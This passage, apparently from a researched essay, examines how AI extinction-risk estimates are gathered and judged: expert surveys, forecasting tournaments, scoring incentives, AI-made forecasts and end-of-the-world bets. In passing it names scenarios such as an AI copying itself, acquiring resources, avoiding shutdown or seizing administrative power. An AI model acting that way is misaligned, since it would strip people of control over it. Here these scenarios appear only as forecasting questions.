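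Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought hardest about AI should give lower numbers, because they would already have come across such examples. Instead, they gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little. That is some reassurance, but people can think about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of rare events such as lightning strikes.

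The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with experts. In September 2024 Karger said his team had not yet done so with superforecasters or specialists, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to survey experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. But without asking experts in two formats, surveys like this can't show whether their answers depend on the format.

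Experts' answers would probably shift less than the public's did, because many experts already had a view and superforecasters handle odds all the time. But the effect could be thousands of times weaker and still matter. If a different form lowered the researchers' median by a factor of only 100, it would fall from 5% to 1 in 2,000. A policy that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1% would then look like a waste of money to the typical researcher. Until somebody runs the test, the 5% is decent evidence that researchers are uneasy but a poor measure of how much.

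### Knowing more and worrying more

People who work on AI safety are less likely to invent a number on the spot, since they have usually discussed the subject for years. They also give much higher numbers than the typical AI researcher. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's.

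Even here the question was ambiguous. It didn't mention AI, and one attendee was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said needn't make the future bad. A third would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like those alive today remained. These attendees had probably thought about their answers, but they interpreted the question somewhat differently.

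The gap between 5% and 25% has two natural explanations. People who study the subject may learn things that worry them, in which case everyone else should pay attention to them. Or people who are already worried may be the ones who choose to study it.

The second process, called a selection effect, can produce a large gap without anybody learning anything. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 put the risk at 30% and 9,000 put it at 3%, so their mean is 5.7%. If one in twenty of the more worried group goes to work on AI safety, but only one in a thousand of the rest, the safety field will have 59 people, the size of the summit sample. Of these, 50 say 30% and 9 say 3%, so their median is 30% and their mean is about 26%. People who look into the arguments and find them weak would widen the gap, because most of them will work on something else.

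The summit's organisers chose whom to invite, which added another layer of selection. One critic complained that the guests mostly held similar views and that the survey amplified views that were already widely heard.

AI researchers' lower numbers are no more neutral than the safety leaders' higher ones, because AI researchers are a selected group too. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason not to spend a career improving it, and having built a career on AI gives researchers a motive to reject that view.

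In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for evidence that experts disagree because some know more than others. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with statements about AI, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask them for a p(doom).

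Most respondents knew little about the safety literature. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the literature better tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

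Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with it. The data are consistent with that explanation but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship. These researchers are bound to know the vocabulary and to be worried, so even a few of them could produce much of a correlation that small. They were also slightly less familiar than the others with some standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work.

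Field also ran an experiment, which in principle is a much better way to separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four short pieces, assigned at random. The first was by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. The second was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, the baseline, was a magazine article on the misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

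If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the first three readings should have raised concern more than the fourth. Concern rose slightly overall, but the data were too weak to show that any of the readings had made a difference. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. One short passage can also teach only so much. The result counts against the hope that sceptics will change their minds as soon as someone explains the argument to them, but it doesn't show what a year of study would do.

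A better test would record people's estimates before they started to study AI risk and again some years later, even if they had lost interest by then. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty with their finding that researchers who had thought more about AI gave higher numbers. They note that more thought presumably improves a forecast, but that people may also think more about AI because they are concerned about it.

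### What a median hides

A median also doesn't show how far apart the individual answers are. The median is 5% whether half of a group says 4% and the other half says 6%, or half says 0.001% and the other half says 9.999%.

Small probabilities are especially hard to tell apart on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, where answers of 0.3% and 1 in a billion both sit on the left-hand edge. A logarithmic scale separates them because each equal step multiplies the probability by ten, so going from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as going from 1% to 10%. Each tenfold step is called an order of magnitude.

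In the tournament's public individual forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%. About half of the 88 answers form a single clump beside zero on an ordinary chart, but a logarithmic scale spreads them out. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero, which can't be shown on a logarithmic scale. For superforecasters and experts together, the middle 90% of the non-zero answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%.

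The 29 AI experts looked more united, with all but two giving answers between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But their forecasts of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. A distant deadline may make a group seem to agree more than it does, because people who disagree about how soon AI could become dangerous can still give similar figures for the rest of the century.

When forecasts are very far apart, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of experts. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.001%, their ordinary mean is about 5%. Their geometric mean, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.00001, which is 0.001, or 0.1%. The ordinary mean is therefore about fifty times the geometric mean, even though both averages include both forecasts. The gap arises because the ordinary mean depends almost entirely on the higher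 forecast, while the geometric mean gives the two equal influence.

The logarithmic scale can also mislead. The safety leaders' estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, which is little more than one order of magnitude, so on that scale they look almost unanimous. Two superforecasters who say 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion are six orders of magnitude apart, but they would agree on nearly every policy because neither thinks the risk is worth spending much money on. The leaders at 5% and 95% might agree on very little. For deciding what a precaution is worth, a gap of 90 percentage points matters more than a factor of a million between two negligible risks.

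Confusion about tiny numbers has little effect on the AI researchers' mean. Grace suspects that many of the answers of 0% and 1% in her survey stood for minute fractions of a percent. But if a quarter of all respondents had said 1% when they meant practically nothing, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only a quarter of a percentage point, from 16.2% to about 16%. Most of the mean comes from people who gave large numbers, so it matters far more whether someone who said 60% would give the same answer again.

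## Whether forecasting tournaments make the numbers more accurate

People who answer a survey lose nothing by being careless, but a forecasting tournament gives them a reason to be careful. They compete for money and reputation, and their forecasts are eventually scored. They also read each other's arguments and revise their numbers. This works well for elections and wars, but if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to receive a score.

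### Why zero is the winning forecast

The temptation to forecast zero comes from one missing term in the Brier score. For someone who believes the probability of extinction is *q* and announces *p*, the expected score would normally be

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The left-hand term is the penalty for failing to predict an extinction that happens, and the right-hand term is the penalty for a false alarm. Nobody will be around to impose the first, which leaves

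(1 − *q*)*p*²

This is lowest at *p* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster whose credence is 20% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for reporting 20%, and 0, the best possible score, for reporting no risk.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check, gives a more everyday version of this problem. A manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay anyone, so the adviser earns the most by saying the risk is zero.

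Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts when the organiser will probably never check the answer, because that shrinks both penalties by the same proportion. The incentive is distorted when the chance of payment depends on the outcome. For example, after a catastrophe that leaves some survivors and a few working banks, a forecaster might be only a tenth as likely to collect as in an ordinary year. If *s* is that fraction and *q* is the probability the forecaster gives the catastrophe, the best announcement is *sq* / (*sq* + 1 − *q*), so someone who believes 20% does best by announcing 2.4%.

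Forecasters may report honestly anyway, out of pride or because they care about the result, but a tournament that relies on these motives is effectively a survey.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed reciprocal scoring as a way around the problem. The organiser randomly splits forecasters with excellent records into two teams and pays each team for predicting the other's median forecast. The organiser can then score both teams within days, even on a question about an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years.

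The method comes from a thought experiment by John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Forecasters may likewise try to match other people's opinions instead of finding the truth. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, a forecaster who believes 20% but correctly expects that median to be 1% loses 0.036 by answering 20% and nothing by answering 1%.

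Karger and colleagues accept that the method offers "only intersubjective truth". They hope that, with the right rules, everybody will expect everybody else to study the question carefully and answer sincerely. The best way to predict the others' answers is then to work out what a careful person would conclude. The rules also have to stop the teams from colluding or settling on a lazy guess that both can predict.

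Reciprocal scoring works best for knowledge that both teams share. Lehmann's example is a game in which two players see the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell one lynx from another. Similarly, a forecaster with an unusual reason to fear AI, or not to fear it, has an incentive to leave that reason out of the forecast. So if a group's p(doom)s converged under reciprocal scoring, it would be hard to tell whether the members had learned something or had just got better at guessing the consensus.

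The early evidence is encouraging but limited. In 2021, Lehmann recounts, Karger's team gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. Some got no reward for accuracy, some were scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and some were paid for predicting what a separate group of superforecasters would say. The people predicting superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. But they may have assumed that superforecasters were close to the truth, which is less obvious when the subject is extinction. The experiment also differed somewhat from the proposed method, in which two similar teams predict each other.

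After reviewing more than 25 such mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that nobody should rely on them yet in science, policy or business. The evidence is thin, and most of the mechanisms are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay.

### Four months of argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts. They spent four months working through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

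The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters of the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite all the discussion and the incentives to share good arguments. The two groups' numbers still differed by a factor of eight at the end, so the tournament can't have made both accurate.

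Some readers blamed the participants. Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might work on things like robot arms. A few months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, might not be enough to absorb an unfamiliar idea. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted to the opposite problem. McCluskey had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress in AI was hype, and had no explanation ready for them.

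### What had happened by 2025

The tournament also included questions about nearer events, partly to see whether people who forecast them well had a particular view of the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasters scored.

Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The percentages below are the probabilities they had given to what then happened.

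| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

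Superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030.

The four results weren't independent. One general speed-up in AI could have produced all of them, in which case they amount to a single test and raise the odds that experts understood AI progress better than superforecasters by a factor of between two and four. If they had been independent, the ratios in the four rows could be multiplied together, and the factor would be about 65. Neither figure shows that the more worried side is right about extinction, because somebody can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it kills everyone.

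Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts had expected faster technical progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

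Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one assuming that nothing would change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all the forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. This was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

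That explanation is a reason to doubt that short-run scores can be used to judge forecasts of doom. A rule that always predicts no change would put the chance of human extinction at zero, and that forecast could never be marked wrong, because nobody would be alive to mark it.

### Which forecasters to believe

People who cite the 0.38% often add that it comes from the better forecasters. In principle, it makes sense to trust people whose other forecasts have turned out well, since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet.

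The results on the resolved questions do not support this argument. When the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not have distinctive views about the end of the world, so a reader would learn very little by asking what they think instead of what experts think.

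The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imperfectly, most participants were fairly good forecasters, and many questions had nothing to do with AI. These limitations could hide a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one. They also apply to both sides, so AI experts can't claim that their more accurate forecasts about mathematics benchmarks vindicate their 3% estimate.

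Forecasting skill may not even carry over from one kind of question about AI to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo that became well known for its accuracy. The technical predictions held up, including the arrival of chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents, but the predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. A p(doom) depends on both kinds of prediction, because it involves guessing how capable AI will become and what governments and companies will do about it.

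### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute's next study tested the complaint that participants hadn't engaged properly. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, recommended by staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and others. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarise that person's view and look for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant 31.

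In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Even this slight convergence owed little to the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover". The study counted only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, so a person could expect more takeovers and still report a lower risk.

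The groups were chosen to hold views as far apart as possible, and 22 people is a small sample. But the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair from opposite camps by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

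Arithmetic helps explain why the effect is so small. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, and both see a 50% chance that the test will find dangerous abilities. If it did, the worried person would go up to 30% and the sceptic to 2%. If it didn't, they would drop to 10% and 0%. The gap would become 28 or 10 points, which averages 19, the same as now. Each person's current estimate already averages over the possible results, so a crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how it will turn out. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts often agreed about the next few years of AI.

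The study did identify where the two groups disagreed. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore about when things go wrong and what counts as a catastrophe.

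The two groups' median forecasts for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years were 1% and 32%, but this gap may not matter much for policy. One participant saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high". Under the threshold rule, that participant is right about any precaution that costs less than about 1% of the loss it would prevent, but wrong about many that cost more.

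One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is sensible for any one person, but if everyone watches their peers for that sign, the group may be slow to react to the evidence.

### Looking for better questions

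Researchers may be able to find questions about the near future that bear on extinction, even if most obvious ones don't. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and named plausible events that would shift it a lot. An event could lead to later ones, like branches of a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria.

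Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. From this the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which depends on how much the answer could change a forecaster's estimate and how likely that change is. Asking whether aliens will invade is a poor question because, although an invasion would change a lot of minds, it almost certainly won't happen.

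Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good question. A worried person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will occur. If it does, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Learning the answer to such a question is between 5% and 10% as valuable as finding out for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe.

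By this measure, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative of all the new questions, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The second most informative new question was about AI systems taking over administrative power, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year.

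The questions that attract the most forecasters seem to provide very little information about extinction, and asking experts what would change their minds is a promising way to find better ones. The evidence is still slight, because it comes from eight people's hurried guesses about tiny probabilities and how their own minds would change. The questions don't start to resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet check whether forecasters who said they would become three times as worried actually do. The top question has another drawback, because a better forecast will be of little help once AI has caused mass deaths and governments have failed to respond.

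### Slow and rapid futures

Since 2025 the institute has put its questions to a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results, including substantial disagreement among the experts. Because the panel is permanent, researchers can repeat a question and see who changes their mind. They first did this in 2026, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

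In its ninth wave of questions, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the proposal for conditional probabilities into practice. It asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

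| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are far more useful than a single p(doom) because they specify an event, three deadlines and a condition. But nobody will be able to judge their accuracy any time soon. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the forecaster who said 1% and the one who said 0.08% will get almost identical scores.

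The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters think that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these medians puts the chance of such an event by 2035 at about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters, so the question may be resolved well before 2050.

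The answer will do little to settle the argument about extinction. Superforecasters, who were the less worried group in 2022, are slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. If one happens, the odds that superforecasters are the better judges will rise by a factor of only 1.13 (70 divided by 62). Forecasters also expected such an event to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and someone could be very good at predicting those without knowing whether an AI will one day try to wipe out humanity.

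Questions that are easy to score can also leave out important events. The panel gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The criterion was clear and the institute applied it correctly, but a forecaster who had predicted almost exactly this would get no credit.

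### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of AI risk made by AI models. Its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that gives the median forecast of four leading models. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

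On 10 September, the models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The panel's experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5% for a similar but unconditional question. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the choice of model could change the result fivefold.

The dashboard also covers smaller losses of life and money. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. AI forecasters can answer hundreds of such questions without getting tired, which should make it easier to find out where they go wrong.

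There is good evidence that AI models can forecast ordinary events. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists areas where that success may not carry over. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the top superforecasters. AIRO relies on conditional questions to estimate how much the risk would rise if AI progressed faster. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be in the upper part of its own forecast range, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

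Both AI and human forecasters also keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, Alexander says, the best of them gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, by the end of the year. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also compares 18 months of forecasts with events and finds that superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind. Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, was more optimistic than most about AI's progress on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

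An AI model has no pay to lose in an apocalypse, so it doesn't have the same incentive to put the risk at zero. But testing the model's accuracy raises a similar problem, because every question with a known answer, on ForecastBench or anywhere else, comes from a world in which humanity survived. No benchmark can therefore penalise a model for giving extinction too low a probability. Models can also find human estimates when they search the web, so their agreement with people may be another case of counting the same opinion twice.

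### The part that can be marked

The panel's two scenarios make a partial fix possible by separating the chance of rapid progress from the chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid. In 2030, people will be able to judge whether progress was rapid. Even that judgment will involve some opinion. An earlier wave asked members to predict what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Still, it should be much easier to agree on how capable AI has become than on how close it came to killing everyone.

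This could improve the overall forecast. The experts' 2% estimate for 2050 lies between their estimates of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress. If those were the only possibilities, the 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. This calculation is rough, because the panel also has a moderate scenario and medians don't combine this neatly. Forecasters who have underestimated the speed of AI progress for years may well do so again. If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 3.4%. If rapid progress actually arrived, it would rise to 5%. Both increases would happen even if their view of how dangerous such AI would be hadn't changed.

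Scoring forecasts of AI progress could therefore correct the experts' overall estimate by a factor of up to 2.5. The two camps' estimates in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150, even though both camps already agreed that powerful AI was very likely to arrive this century. They disagreed almost entirely about what would happen afterwards, and no one has yet found a way to score forecasts about that in a tournament.

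## Whether wagers can hold forecasters to account

Two people who disagree about the future can bet on it without the organiser that a tournament needs to keep score. Some economists think that anyone who makes forecasts in public should be ready to bet on them. Their slogan comes from *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (Tabarrok, 2012), which Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University wrote when critics were attacking Nate Silver's forecasts of that year's American presidential election. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok later explained that the tax works because people who talk bullshit lose more bets, and because the prospect of losing makes everyone think harder before they speak.

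Tabarrok wanted Silver's newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at Silver's own odds, on a side chosen at random, and to tell him which side only after the election. Silver would then have no reason to hope for either result. But the scheme wouldn't penalize bad odds, because that requires someone with a better estimate to choose the side. If Silver said 90% when the true chance was 70%, buying a $1 ticket at 90 cents would lose 20 cents on average and selling one would gain 20 cents, so a randomly chosen side would average out to zero.

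Robin Hanson, also at George Mason, has long promoted prediction markets, where anyone can trade a contract that pays $1 if some event happens. A price of 30 cents serves as a 30% forecast, because anyone who thinks it is wrong can trade against it and profit if they are right. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that a market also pays more for unpopular ideas that turn out to be right. Someone who buys at 5 cents and wins gets back twenty times their stake, while a winning bet at even odds only doubles it.

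Their colleague Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), described the shared view as "one simple proposition", that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. Caplan has written a Bettor's Oath, which promises not to shame the loser of a bet, since a loser has more honour than people who never risk anything. Another Econlib (2013) post reproduces a Twitter exchange in which someone asked why fans of betting didn't bet more, and Caplan replied that getting people who are wrong to bet was "like pulling teeth".

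Tyler Cowen fears that an obligation to bet would be a tax on ideas. Caplan, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, answers that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners object. His answer is reasonable for claims that a bet can settle.

A more technical objection is that people can hedge their bets. The economist Noah Smith once hedged a bet elsewhere so that he couldn't lose, which meant that his bets revealed nothing about his beliefs. Tabarrok replied that most bets are too unusual to hedge, because no other market offers the same thing. A bet on the end of the world is an exception, because it is very similar to a loan, which any bank offers.

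### Paying the pessimist first

Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct. The economist Garett Jones suggested a way round this in 2012. *Betting on bad futures* explains it using Alice, who thinks the world will end a year from tomorrow, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob pays Alice now so she can enjoy the money for a year. If the world is still there after that, she pays him back with something extra.

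Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The terms favor Caplan because the world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky would therefore owe the $200 even if AI had killed all but a few thousand people. Caplan also wins if a human deliberately ends the world using an AI under that person's control.

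How worried must somebody be to take Yudkowsky's side? Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, that they would just be willing to pay on a loan if they were sure the world would survive, and let *p* be their probability of doom by 2030. The repayment is 13 years away and happens only if the world survives, so its cost in today's money is (1 − *p*) × $200 / (1 + *r*)¹³. Setting that equal to the $100 they receive gives the break-even point:

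*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate they would pay anyway | Chance of doom at which they break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

So someone who takes the bet might have a p(doom) of 35%, or a p(doom) of 6% and a greater need for cash. Someone willing to borrow at 6% could take it even if they thought AI was harmless.

Even the 35% is suspect, because a borrower wouldn't have to repay a bank after an apocalypse either. If the world survives, a person who can borrow $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation will owe about $129 in 2030, in today's money, rather than the $200 owed to Caplan. The bank loan is therefore the better deal whatever p(doom) is. On financial grounds alone, only someone who couldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere should have accepted Caplan's money. In a comment on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked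 how the bet differed from any other loan, though he thought it was fine if the point was for two prominent intellectuals to go on record.

Caplan's willingness to pay reveals even less about his view of AI. He called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Doom would also have wiped out the $100 if he had put it in government bonds. So anyone who planned to save the money until 2030 should like these terms, whatever they think of AI, provided they trust the borrower. If Caplan put the chance of being repaid in a surviving world at 80%, his expected return would fall from 5.5% a year to 3.7%. One reader suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was connected to his belief in doom, and another thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle the bet.

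Yudkowsky was the first to say that people shouldn't read much into his bet with Caplan, writing that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He plainly hopes to lose it. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's amazing luck by getting him to bet on the survival of the world.

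### A shorter loan

A second bet, nine years later, is better evidence of belief. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date in 2030. Doubling in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Over four years, the break-even chance of doom is 46% for someone who would otherwise pay 2% interest and 39% for someone who would pay 5%. Interest has less time to compound than in the 13-year bet, so the break-even chance depends far less on the rate assumed.

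Colbourn could presumably still have found a cheaper loan. He has also taken a €10,000 bet on AI doom, and said at the time that he wanted to show how serious he was and that a smaller sum wouldn't have the same impact. Publicity is a good reason to bet, but any estimate of his p(doom) based on his bets has to be lowered to account for whatever he paid for publicity.

Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. For most of them this isn't obvious, because a 20% chance of doom spread over 20 years justifies only about 1.1 percentage points of extra interest a year, which is less than the gap between the rates on a mortgage and most unsecured loans. The argument has more force against somebody who puts a 90% probability on doom within ten years, who could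 justify paying about 26 points extra. But that person may care mostly about the 10% of futures in which they survive, and would rather not be bankrupt in them.

### What an extinction contract is worth

Adding more bettors through a prediction market doesn't solve the problem. If a contract pays $1 if humanity is extinct in ten years, buyers who expect extinction have no financial reason to push its price up to the probability they assign to it, because they could never collect.

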